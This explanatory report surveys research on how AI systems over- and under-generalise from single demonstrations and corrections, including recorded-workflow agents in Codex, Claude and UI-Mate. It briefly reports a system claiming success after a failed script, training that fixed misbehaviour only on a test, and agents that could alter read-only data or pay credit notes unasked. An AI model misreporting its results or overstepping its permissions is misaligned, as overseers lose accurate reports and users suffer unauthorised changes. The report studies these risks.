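### Mistakes that teachers do not notice

A teacher who sees a program go wrong can correct it, but many errors go unseen. *Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008) draws lessons from three systems that Lau and her colleagues built at IBM and elsewhere. One of them, CoScripter, records tasks on websites as a readable list of steps. If it misinterpreted one step, the rest of the script usually went wrong, but the system still reported success. Few users watched closely enough to notice.

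SMARTedit learned repetitive text edits from a user's examples, but a single mistake in one example could leave no program that fitted them all, and the user then had to start again. Users also wanted to correct a wrong instruction directly, without recording another example.

Sheepdog learned to configure Windows computers from recordings of experts. It stored what it learned in a statistical model that nobody could read, so the only way to find out what a procedure would do was to run it. System administrators worried that a procedure they sent to a client might erase the client's hard disk. Lau points out that even 99% accuracy won't keep users' trust if the remaining 1% can be destructive. Myers and McDaniel report that users also hesitated to let another system, Eager, take over repetitive work, because it did not show when it would stop.

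Lau's lessons, drawn from user studies and informal feedback, show that these problems occur, but she doesn't report how often. A more recent result from ALLOY fits her point about attention. ALLOY displayed its workflow beside the browser and updated it as people demonstrated the task, but only two of the 12 participants said they had noticed the changes. Participants often found an error only after the agent had produced a wrong result, which in the bookkeeper's case would be a payment.

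## Language models given one example or one correction

A teacher can find out which rule a model has learned before it makes a wrong payment. Researchers give the model examples that fit two rules, then test it on a case where the rules disagree. The examples give no reason to prefer either rule, so the model's answer reveals its inductive bias. A credit note can distinguish "pay everything" from "pay invoices", because it would be paid only under the first rule.

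### Examples that fit two rules

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) built six sentence-sorting tasks in which examples can fit more than one rule. Suppose "The bear is in the meadow" is labelled X and "The researcher is in the museum" is labelled Y. X could mean that the sentence mentions an animal or that it mentions an outdoor place. "The bear is in the museum" would distinguish the two rules, because it mentions an animal but not an outdoor place.

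When the instruction didn't say which feature mattered, people and many models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. But people scored 100% when the rule was whether a sentence contained "not", apparently because they assumed a negation was important. When the instruction named the feature, people scored 100% on all but one task. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 came close, and most other models did far worse.

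With up to 20 examples and feedback after each answer, text-davinci-002 did better than people, who may have been tired or distracted. But every model fell well short of an ideal learner, which answers correctly as soon as the examples determine the rule. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned an older GPT-3 model on 272 prompts with ambiguous examples from four tasks. It then matched text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning on similar prompts without the ambiguity gave no improvement, so the model seems to have needed training in telling rules apart.

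In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tried to change which rule a model chose. They put 16 examples in each prompt, with labels that fit either of two rules, such as positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. On positive restaurant reviews, GPT-3 strongly favoured sorting by sentiment over topic.

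They then tried to make text-davinci-002 use the less obvious feature. Averaged over several tasks, it did so in 30.5% of test cases without help. Replacing half the examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule raised this to 51.6%. Stating the rule in an instruction gave 54.7%, and adding a short explanation to each example gave 64.3%. Some features were especially hard to teach. In one task, the best method got the model to sort by sentence length only 54% of the time.

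In the theory of learning from examples, one example that contradicts a rule eliminates it, but in these models eight contradicting examples often failed to overcome a strong preference. Both studies used models that are now several years old, and Si and colleagues used many examples, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how current systems respond to a single example.

### What newer models do

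Well-chosen examples still help newer models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared examples that fit several rules with examples that fit only one, using models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Accuracy was higher when the examples fit only one rule, whether the models were given two, four or eight examples, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples.

A model's preference can also vary between attempts. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), models wrote text using invented grammatical rules, and some added the ending "-qw" to words that should not have had it. In one run, a Llama model added it to verbs, nouns and adverbs, producing words such as "togetherqw". In another, a Qwen model added it to every verb. Each model tended to keep the same rule throughout a run. One test of a taught behaviour may therefore not show what the model will do next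 time.

Asking the model to state its rule is not a reliable check either. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four models 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to leave only one possible rule. The models often predicted new labels accurately but described the rule wrongly, typically by including irrelevant features or allowing too many values for relevant ones. Training them to state rules as well as apply them helped a lot, while letting them reason before answering did not reliably help. A bookkeeper who asks an agent "what did you learn?" could therefore get a description that does not match its behaviour.

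People and models also differ in what they infer. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 psychology experiments on 50 language models. In the text experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, whereas answers from one half of the participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. The models also gave nearly the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. A model may therefore treat the meaning of an example as obvious even when people disagree about it.

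Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, wrote 3,500 prompts to test whether models apply a false rule beyond the examples that teach it. Each prompt gives several examples that follow the rule, then asks a question about the real world. In one, a user presents a personal theory that force equals mass times final velocity, divided by time, and gives three worked answers. The user then asks for the "actual" average net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The theory gives 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 8 newtons because force depends on the change in velocity.

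OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the true rule in 55% of its answers that matched one of the two rules. The other five leading models tested ranged from 45% down to 14% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a family of smaller Qwen models, the larger ones were better at learning from ordinary examples but slightly worse at rejecting the false rule. Removing the worked examples raised the share of true answers by 30 percentage points on average, while removing the user's statement of the theory raised it by 8.

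The test is somewhat harsh because a user who supplies a formula and three worked answers might want the fourth worked out the same way. The word "actual" is a small hint otherwise, though bookkeepers give small hints too. The examples also repeat a rule several times, so the results do not show how strongly a single case would mislead the model.

### How many examples a sentence is worth

A teacher who can also describe the task does not have to convey all of it through one recording. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) worked out how much a description adds by counting the demonstrations needed to reduce a learner's error by the same amount.

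They used a simple task in which the learner has to find five hidden weights. Each demonstration gives five random numbers and their weighted sum, with some noise. A description gives approximate values for the weights. Its precision, c, is 1 divided by the variance of the true weights around those values. With d weights, the expected error from the description alone is d/c. If the learner knows almost nothing beforehand, the error after t demonstrations and no description is

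d / (t − d − 1)

The two errors are equal when t = c + d + 1. With five weights and a precision of 100, the learner needs about 106 demonstrations to do as well as it would with the description. It learns about only one combination of the five weights from one demonstration.

If there is a 10% chance that the same description belongs to another task, as an outdated instruction might, it is worth only 4.7 demonstrations at the start, and making it more precise hardly helps. After 100 demonstrations, it is worth another 83.5, because the learner can now check whether it applies. A description that covers only part of the task can also become more valuable as demonstrations accumulate. One that gives three of the five weights is worth 3.2 demonstrations at the start and 44 after 100.

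Language models did not use precise descriptions this well when they answered immediately. With reasoning, most had an error close to the ideal learner's. Three models tested with reasoning also relied less on a description when the demonstrations contradicted it.

The numbers apply only to this artificial task, but the principle also applies to recordings. The instruction "Pay invoices, but file credit notes without paying" rules out a program that also pays credit notes, which no number of recorded invoice payments could rule out. The recording adds details that the instruction omits, such as which folder to use, and can show whether the instruction is about the right task.

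### A failed attempt as an example

An agent's transcript can contain unintended examples. When a tool call fails, most agent software adds the call and the error message to the transcript, then asks the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that in small models the failed call acts partly as an example to follow, though it should be one to avoid.

Gumaan tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Each test used a fixed faulty call, such as one with a missing argument or a misspelled tool name. Before the failure, that exact call was never a model's most likely next action. With the failure in the transcript, the models would have repeated it word for word in 19% of cases on average. The smallest model would have done so in 43% of cases, and two of the larger ones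 in none. But the failed call became more probable in all six models. Its average probability among four possible calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find the cause, Gumaan also replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded." This splits the rise in the call's log-probability into two parts:

- **Copying:** log p(call, neutral message) − log p(call, before the attempt)
- **Reading the error:** log p(call, error message) − log p(call, neutral message)

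Copying accounted for 83% of the rise. In the office tests, the error message raised the probability slightly further, perhaps because the tool and the argument appeared in it again. In a second test, models repaired short Python programs. There, the error message made them slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, so they could get some information from it, but the copying effect was about 60 times as large.

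Gumaan then let one model with 500 million parameters work freely on 24 office tasks and changed how the software handled failures.

| What happens after a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message stay in the transcript | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A short description of the failure replaces the call | 16% | 33% |
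| The software deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
| The call stays, but the software blocks the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the attempt made repetition much worse because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the error. The model always chose its most probable next word, so it made the same call again. Random sampling would weaken this effect. The instruction made no clear difference to repetition, though the model solved more tasks with it. Blocking the call reduced repetition most but did not help the model find a better call.

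Within a model family, the larger version showed a smaller effect. Extending the trend suggests that the effect disappears at around 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 billion to 79 billion. Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion, so the study does not show whether leading models have the problem.

The result supports the concern from the experiment on "Tommy laughed Mary", in which evidence for one pattern also strengthened a related error. If a bookkeeper records a mistaken payment and then corrects it, a learner of this kind, learning from that record, might become more likely to repeat the mistaken payment. Agents that look up whole stored episodes could face a similar problem, which a later section examines.

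### One sentence of feedback in the weights

A lesson given in a prompt lasts only until the software removes it, whereas fine-tuning makes the lesson part of the model. *RLVF* studies corrections such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". In its baseline, every prompt includes the correction and an instruction to follow it only where relevant. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral, often followed the correction where it was irrelevant too.

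The paper's own method, C3PO, turns the sentence into training data that covers both sides of the boundary. One correction in the paper asks for code without explanations in answer to specific Python questions. C3PO handles it as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts where the correction might matter, such as data structures in various programming languages.
2. For each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts, such as a request for a queue in Python. It also writes near-scope prompts, which look related but should get the usual treatment. One asks whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
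3. C3PO adds out-of-scope prompts from an existing collection, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
4. The original model answers all the prompts, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the correction.
5. Fine-tuning teaches the model to prefer the revised answers for in-scope prompts and to keep giving its original answers to the rest.

The last step minimises a sum of three losses:

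L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope)

L_DPO falls as the model comes to favour the revised answer over the original. Each L_SFT term rises if the model becomes less likely to give its original answer. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. The near-scope prompts serve the same purpose as Winston's near misses, but GPT-4 writes them, so the user does not have to.

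The table shows average scores over 100 corrections. In the middle column, 1 means the new answers follow the correction much better than the old ones. In the last column, 0 means nothing changed where the correction does not apply.

| Method | Follows the correction where it applies | Changes behaviour where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Correction in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
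| Fine-tuning to imitate the revised in-scope answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning to prefer revised answers, with in-scope prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Compared with the prompt, C3PO reduced unwanted changes by 0.35 points, or about 70%, and lost about 17% of the wanted effect. The paper's summary gives a reduction of 30%. Without the two protective terms, the same kind of training changed behaviour outside the scope about as much as the prompt did. When the researchers protected the old behaviour more strictly, by making the model match the original model's full set of word probabilities on other prompts, it followed the correction much less where it should have.

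These scores depend on how GPT-4 interpreted the scope of each instruction. GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts for both training and testing, and it judged most of the answers. If the user meant something narrower or wider, C3PO could score well and still learn the wrong boundary. For example, GPT-4 would have to treat a chat message to the boss as either in or out of scope for "don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", though the user hasn't said which.

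Li and colleagues later used a related idea to train models to judge when examples apply. They paired prompts containing the same question. The rule behind the examples was valid in one prompt, while the wording of the other indicated that the rule was only a private theory or was not in use. On their test of false rules, this training raised the share of true answers from 24% to 37% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 21% to 43% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did not improve. Training the 14-billion-parameter model only to follow examples more closely reduced its share of true answers to 8%.

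Most other later work is about keeping more of the feedback's content, which is a separate problem from limiting where the feedback applies. For instance, in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train on answers paired with written comments, because reducing the comments to a single numerical score would discard most of their content. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges such methods by how much of the original critique they keep.

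### Changing one fact

Knowledge editing tries to change a single fact in a model's weights. The intended scope of an edit is narrow and easy to state, so editing is a useful test of whether a model over-generalises from one example. *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small GPT-2 model edited to place the Louvre in Rome. Ordinary tests suggested that the edit had not affected other facts. But when the prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the model could also give Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace.

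The researchers extended an existing test by putting the edited fact in front of questions about other subjects. The edited models then made many more mistakes, which the original test had missed. An invoice agent could pass a similar test on separate documents and still fail when an email mentions both an invoice and a credit note.

Edits can also spread too little. A model edited to place the Louvre in Rome should also place it in Italy and recognise that a visitor from Paris would need to travel there. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested about 5,000 edits and found that the editing methods often failed to update such related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, so they show that one edit can spread both too far and too little, but not how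 often this happens now.

### One maths problem and a million attempts

Training on a single example can also improve a model across a subject. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on one problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 varied problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6% with the best single problem. Training on 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score.

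In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, and training makes those with the correct final answer more likely. This model made 1,024 attempts at its one problem at each step. Before step 100, it was already solving the problem almost every time, yet its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Training on one problem therefore involved over a million attempts, far more experience than copying one worked solution provides.

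Researchers debate whether this training teaches the model any mathematics. Several findings suggest it mostly brings out what the model could already do. The untrained model usually got every step of the sail problem right except the final cube root, and 58% of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The answer key gave 12.8, but training with that answer still worked. Almost any problem from the larger set gave a gain of 30 points or more, unless it was so hard that the model rarely earned a reward. Some of the gain came from writing answers in the expected format. Training that rewarded only variety in the model's output, without checking any answers, still added 27.4 points.

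Wang and colleagues also have evidence that training on some problems, including the one about the sail, produced gains beyond those from fixing the format. Most of the effect came from rewarding correct answers. The model also rechecked its own work more often in later tests, which could be a change in how it solves problems, even if it already knew the mathematics.

The sail problem cannot have taught the model the geometry and number theory it later used, because the training signal was a single number. Most plausibly, training made the model use its existing knowledge more often and more fully. The researchers wanted better answers on every problem, so the wide spread of this effect was welcome. A user who wanted long, self-checking answers to only one type of question would see the same spread as over-generalisation.

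### Lessons that stay too narrow

Models can also generalise too little, even when trained on many examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), a study of older versions of Anthropic's Claude, found that training a model on cases similar to a particular test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. The training cases were consistent both with behaving well in general and with behaving well only in situations like the test.

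Other training carried over much further. When the researchers taught a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, though the two situations were quite different. Documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. The training may have worked because reasons apply to more situations than a set of similar cases does, but these experiments don't establish the cause.

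Despite such successes, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### How both failures occur in one model

How far a lesson spreads depends on which situations the model treats as similar, and these may differ from the ones the teacher had in mind. One sentence about emojis can therefore affect unrelated messages, while a long course of training can change behaviour only in its original context.

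Fine-tuning makes over-generalisation likely because the model uses the same weights for many tasks. A change that suppresses emojis in work emails can also affect messages to friends if the model uses similar internal features for both. A change learned in a recognisable test can have little effect elsewhere if it depends on features that appear only in that test. More examples of the same kind strengthen the change without showing the model which of these features should matter. This explanation is plausible and fits the results described here, but researchers have not traced the mechanism in most of the experiments.

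Making a model more cautious in general is a poor remedy because it reduces over-generalisation but adds under-generalisation. In the *RLVF* experiments, having the model first consider whether a correction applied cut unwanted changes by half, but it also made the model follow the correction much less where it should have. C3PO gave a better balance because it gave the model examples of where the correction applied and where it didn't.

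A single correction could lead to both failures. If the bookkeeper tells the agent not to pay a credit note, the agent might stop paying invoices that merely mention an earlier credit, because they share the word "credit". It might also accept a negative invoice for payment, because that document is still labelled "invoice".

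## Agents that follow a recorded demonstration

If an agent that can click and type misreads a credit note, it can make a payment by mistake. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all announced agents that learn from a recording. How such an agent stores what it learned affects how easily a user can correct it.

### What the products record and keep

Google's "teach and repeat" method, announced in May 2025, raises the problem of scope because the browser agent has to work out which tasks are similar to the one it was shown.

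Anthropic's two recording features save a demonstration in different forms. Claude in Chrome, which gained workflow recording in December 2025, saves a shortcut built around a prompt, and Cowork writes a skill. A skill is a text file, so the bookkeeper could open it and add that credit notes are not bills.

OpenAI released its version for Codex on 18 June 2026, according to *Record and Replay* (2026), an article on how the feature works. The user starts and stops the recording, and Codex turns it into what OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* calls an "inspectable, editable skill". At first the feature ran only on Macs outside the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The skills use the same open format as several competing agents, so one company's model may write a skill that another's later interprets.

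OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in eesel AI's *OpenAI Codex record and replay, explained*, recommends recording a workflow when it is repetitive, depends on the user's preferences, or "is easier to show than to describe in a prompt". But a user who finds a task hard to describe may also find it hard to notice that the finished skill is missing a condition.

The website Daily IT reports that Codex identifies which inputs will change and records how to verify the result. Both steps help when the content changes. For the March recording, the changing inputs would be the month and the amount, and the check might be that the bank confirms the payment. That check would not catch an agent that mistakenly paid a credit note, because the bank would confirm that payment too.

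OpenAI's announcement gives no failure rate. Some figures are available for research systems that also learn from recordings, but the products may perform differently.

### Following every step

The simplest way to use a recording is to follow it exactly. Li, Hultquist and colleagues (2025) argue in *Instruction Agent* that users sometimes need this. For example, someone whose shopping password is saved in Firefox may be able to order only from that browser, but an agent without a demonstration tends to choose the most common method.

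Their agent uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn each recorded action into a sentence describing the action and its expected effect. The agent then works through the sentences in order. One model finds the target on the screen, and GPT-4o writes the code for the click. GPT-4o also acts as a verifier, comparing screenshots from before and after the click to decide whether the step worked. If it didn't, a component called the backtracker tries to restore the earlier screen so the agent can retry the step.

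Li and colleagues tested the agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. They randomly selected 20 of the 130 tasks that three leading open-source agents had all failed. With one demonstration of each task, their agent solved 12 (60%). It solved nine without the backtracker and eight without either the backtracker or the verifier.

The other agents scored 0% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. The researchers also didn't run their own agent without demonstrations, so the result doesn't show how much of its success came from the recordings.

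One of the agent's instruction lists has 21 steps for bookmarking the web pages of four researchers in a folder called "Liked Authors". It names all four people and locates one of them in the "second row, third column" of a page. If a user wanted to bookmark another project's team, an agent following this list would still look for the same four people. The verifier would not catch the mistake, because it compares each click only with the description of that click.

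Given the March recording, a strict agent would enter 1,656.25 euros whatever document had arrived, as the replay program would. Li and colleagues suggest that small edits can often adapt a demonstration to a similar task, but they tested each demonstration only on the task it showed.

### Working out what each action was for

An agent that is to reuse a recording with another file or date has to know the purpose of each action. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ShowUI-Aloha*, describe a system that writes this down in three steps:

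1. It cleans up the recording by joining keystrokes into text and mouse movements into complete drags.
2. For each action, it saves an image of the whole screen and a close-up, with a red cross on a click or a red line along a drag.
3. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, looks at both images and up to three earlier steps. It writes down what is on the screen, what the user seems to intend, what the user does and what should happen next.

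In one recording, a user types "GITHUB" into the computer's search bar. The model writes that the user wants to find and possibly open the program GitHub Desktop. That is a reasonable guess, but someone looking for a document about GitHub might type the same thing. The written intention therefore rests partly on the model's assumptions, and an agent that reads it later can't separate those from what the user did.

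A planning model receives each new request along with the current screen and these notes, which it uses as a guide. In one example, the task was to edit a file, copy it into a project folder and record the change in GitHub Desktop. An agent without a demonstration skipped the copying, then got stuck trying to record a change that GitHub Desktop could not detect.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 361 OSWorld tasks and deliberately changed the details between teaching and testing. For example, a person demonstrated copying a single file called "pikachu" from one folder to another, and the test task was to copy every file whose name ended in "failed.ipynb" while keeping the folder structure. The system solved 217 tasks (60.1%), and its success rate ranged from 91% in the Chrome browser to 38% on tasks that involved several applications. On a set of 30 tasks, it solved 63.3% with demonstrations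 and 36.7% without.

This is better evidence of reuse than a test on the demonstrated task, because copying the old file names would have failed. But the recording of "pikachu" contains nothing about which files to copy or leave alone. The agent learned that from the written request. A scheduled agent whose only instruction is "handle this month's documents" would not have that information.

### Letting the live screen override the recording

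Tencent's Hy Frontier Team (2026), in *UI-Mate*, describes an agent that can depart from a recording when the screen calls for something else. It uses a recording as follows:

1. A vision-language model examines the screenshots from before and after each recorded action. It describes the screen, the user's intention, the action and how to recognise the target.
2. The system divides the recording into subtasks. Each has a goal, a completion check and a list of actions, without screen coordinates.
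3. During a new task, the agent sees the goals of all the subtasks, marked as done, current or still to do. It sees the detailed actions only for the current subtask, because showing the whole demonstration could lead the model to follow steps from later stages.
4. The agent chooses each action from the live screen. It can skip a recorded step, add a missing one or change the plan.
5. When the screen satisfies the completion check, the agent reports that the subtask is complete and moves to the next one.

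In Jiang and colleagues' definition of a procedure, the completion check corresponds to T, which determines when the procedure has finished. The action list provides most of π, which chooses what to do. Nothing in the stored workflow corresponds to C, the condition for using the procedure. In UI-Mate's desktop application, the user supplies this condition by choosing a saved workflow and attaching it to a task.

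A completion check can't replace that condition, because a check such as "the bank shows the payment as confirmed" would still pass if the agent wrongly paid a credit note. The live screen might help because it would show the words "credit note", but only if the model treats those words as a reason to depart from the recording.

The researchers trained the model to detect mismatches between the workflow and the screen, because a model trained only on matching workflows can learn to copy the next step without using the screen. In most training examples, the workflow matched the screen. In some, it matched only partly, and the model had to correct the steps that did not fit. In others, it was unrelated, and the model had to ignore it and act from the screen alone. The researchers also omitted minor actions, such as scrolling, from the training workflows so that the model could not simply copy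 even a matching one.

Training on unrelated workflows comes closest to teaching an agent when a demonstration applies. But in those examples the model still has a task to complete, and it learns to complete it without the recording. The bookkeeper's agent needs to recognise that it should not make a payment, even though it knows how.

### A recording of the very same task

To test UI-Mate, the Tencent team built OSWorkerBench, a benchmark of 100 long office tasks in 41 applications, such as email, calendars and customer databases. The agent attempted 33 of the tasks three times with one demonstration and three times without. With the demonstration, strict success, which requires every part of the final result to be correct, rose from 17.2% to 35.4%, and the average score with partial credit rose from 67.9% to 81.1%.

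Much of the gain seems to come from the agent completing the whole task. One task required the agent to sort six emails and then update several applications for every promising customer. Without a demonstration, it sorted all six correctly but dealt with only one of the two customers marked "Hot" before declaring the task complete. The demonstration showed how to repeat the procedure for each customer, but not which customers qualified. With it, the agent's average score on this task rose from 53% to 98%.

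But for each of the 33 tasks, the demonstration showed a stronger agent completing that same task. People then removed detours and made sure the recording did not reveal answers such as data values. *UI-Mate* warns against interpreting the gain as transfer to other versions of a task. The comparison shows that the agent can use a correct procedure, which is useful for a job that hardly changes, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if given the March recording in April.

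Even under these conditions, demonstrations lowered scores on four of the 33 tasks. In a separate test on 30 OSWorld tasks, they raised the average score from 40.3% to 65.8% but lowered scores on four tasks. UI-Mate solved one of those four in all five attempts without a demonstration and in none of five attempts with one. This is negative transfer in the strict sense, because the comparison is with the same agent without a demonstration. The researchers suggest that the agent may misapply a procedure or follow it when it conflicts with the screen, but they don't establish what went wrong in that task.

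A demonstration can also change how an agent works without improving the result. Kimi K2.6, another model the team tested, often typed commands instead of clicking through menus. On a task that involved setting up a note-taking program, it averaged 193 steps without a demonstration and 463 with a demonstration that used menus. Its score barely changed, from 86.7% to 87.3%.

The 30 OSWorld tasks also give a reason to distrust the 0% scores in the Instruction Agent comparison. The Tencent team had selected tasks that UI-Mate failed without a demonstration, but when UI-Mate tried them again, still without one, it solved six in all five attempts. Agents that have failed a task once may therefore do better on another attempt, and a comparison that reuses their original failures will make a new method look better than it is.

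### The pairs that would measure transfer

OSWorkerBench includes material for testing transfer. For 45 of its tasks, a person recorded a demonstration of a related task with the same general structure but different names, values and starting conditions. Because people made these recordings, they are closer to what a user would make. The Tencent team has published no overall result for the 45 pairs.

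The researchers did try ten of them in a pilot, repeating the demonstrated segment to match the number of items in the new task. If a recording showed one customer and the new task had four, for instance, the agent would get the segment four times. The adjusted demonstrations helped on balance, but the results were too unstable to report as a main finding. The adjustment also supplies part of what the agent should have inferred, which is how often to repeat the procedure. Prolex had a similar problem when it was given only one sheet and left out the loop.

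A full result on the 45 pairs would show whether an agent can adapt the details of a procedure. It would show less about over-generalisation, because the researchers chose each pair so that the demonstrated procedure would be useful, and an agent that always applied its recording with the right changes would do well.

The benchmark's scoring could support a stricter test. It checks for extra results as well as missing or incorrect ones, and some tasks require the agent to leave certain records unchanged, so an agent that updated a customer's record it should have ignored could lose points. But the published scores combine such errors with omissions, and most of the examples the researchers describe are omissions, such as an empty field or a message the agent never sent.

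### Reusing a skill when the request changes

*Work2Skill* provides the most direct test of changed requirements. The framework gives an agent the original request and a recording that includes screenshots, video and a log of actions. The agent can go back to any part of the recording while it writes a skill. The framework instructs the agent to replace names and dates from the recording with references to the new task, but to keep formulas, selection rules and stopping conditions.

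According to one instruction on scope, a recorded change "demonstrates interface mechanics but does not authorize an extra persistent mutation". An extra persistent mutation is a lasting change that the task did not ask for. For the bookkeeper, a recorded payment would show how to make a payment without giving permission to make one.

*Work2Skill* tested the skills on 64 simulated office and everyday tasks, then on a changed version of each task in the same application. One task changed from booking an evening flight to New York with a left-side seat to booking a morning flight to Philadelphia with a right-side seat. Another changed from selecting a user's three largest holdings on a betting market to selecting the two smallest. For the changed versions, the agents used the skills from the original tasks without seeing another recording.

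The table shows average scores on the changed tasks, out of 100. The two middle columns use text from other methods for processing the same recordings. The ShowUI-Aloha text contains only its list of actions, not its notes on the user's intentions.

| Model that did the task | No guidance | List of actions from ShowUI-Aloha | Tutorial from Demo2Tutorial | Skill from Work2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
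| GPT-5.5 | 73.5 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.3 | 82.7 | 81.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42.9 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.8 | 32.0 | 30.7 | 36.3 |

The Work2Skill skills helped all four models, by 3.9 to 8.6 points. The average gain was 7.3 points on the changed tasks and 7.8 on the original ones, so most of the benefit remained when the tasks changed. The other two kinds of guidance each lowered the score for two of the four models. Some of these differences are under one point and could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that the way a system writes up a recording affects how well the lesson transfers.

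How much a skill helps also depends on which model wrote it. On the original tasks, GPT-5.5 gained 10.5 points from skills it had written itself, but only 1.1 from skills that the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B had written from the same recordings. This matters for products that share a skill format, because a user could record a task with a weak model and run it with a strong one, which would then rely on the weak model's account of what the user did.

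### What a generated skill keeps

A complete skill from the *Work2Skill* experiments shows both good and bad generalisation. The user had asked for a restaurant table for ten, with three other "Scranton-area restaurants" as a fallback. The skill replaced the restaurant's name, the date and the number of guests with general terms. It also added a sensible condition that the request had not stated. If the requested time was unavailable, the agent was to accept another only if the task allowed it.

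But the skill kept Scranton in its description, as a way to find "fallback Scranton-area restaurants", and in its steps, which count only restaurants in that area. In another city, an agent might follow those steps and look in the wrong place, which would be literal copying. It might also read the description and decide that the skill does not apply, which would be under-generalisation. Work2Skill checks that a finished skill has the right structure, but does not run it or check that its rules are correct.

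The tests do not show which of these errors is more likely, because the researchers assigned the matching skill to each task in advance. They also put the skill's full text in the agent's prompt, with a reminder that the user's request takes priority. The agent in these tests would therefore always have seen a warning about credit notes in the body of a skill, whereas an agent in ordinary use reads the body only after choosing the skill.

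At least one of the changed tasks comes close to testing misuse. The original request was to continue an unfinished tax return up to the review stage without submitting it. The new request was to look up details of a return already filed, without changing anything. An agent that repeated the recorded steps could alter data it was only allowed to read. But the published scores are averages over all 64 tasks, so they do not show how agents handled this case.

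### How much harm would cancel the benefit

In all these tests, someone had already matched the recording to a task it was meant to help with. The results therefore measure how much a recording helps when the agent should use it. A user deciding whether to teach an agent this way also needs to know how often a recording makes the agent act when it shouldn't.

Suppose a supplier sends 95 invoices and 5 credit notes, and a recording raises the share of invoices that the agent handles correctly by 18 percentage points, the gain in strict success on OSWorkerBench. The agent would then handle about 17 more invoices correctly. But suppose the recording also made it pay all five credit notes, which it would otherwise have left alone. Teaching would then be worthwhile only if a wrong payment cost less than about three and a half times the value of a correctly handled invoice. A mistaken payment of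 1,656.25 euros could easily cost far more than the few minutes saved on an invoice are worth.

The figure of five wrong payments is an assumption, because none of these studies measured it. To estimate it, researchers would have to give agents recordings along with similar tasks that call for a different action, then compare the results with those of the same agents without the recordings.

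## Experiments on lessons carried into the wrong task

Several studies make at least part of this comparison by giving an agent experience from earlier tasks, then setting it a new task that differs in some way. Most also run the same agent on the new task without that experience. The experience usually comes from the agent's own work rather than a person's recording, but the agent receives it in a similar form, as a history, a note or a skill.

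### A repaired mistake handed to the next task

In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) tested whether correcting an agent's mistake makes the experience more useful later. On tasks that an agent had failed, a simulated user gave feedback and the agent repaired its work until it passed, within ten rounds. The agent then started afresh on a related task with either no earlier experience, a record of the failed attempt, or a record that included the repair.

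The experiments covered three settings, each with 100 pairs of tasks. The first, ThinkingBox, simulates business processes in insurance and consulting. The other two used the same 100 pairs of banking, law and consulting tasks from the APEX-Agents benchmark. In one, the agent received only text, while in the other it also inherited the files from the earlier task. The agents ran on DeepSeek models in all three settings.

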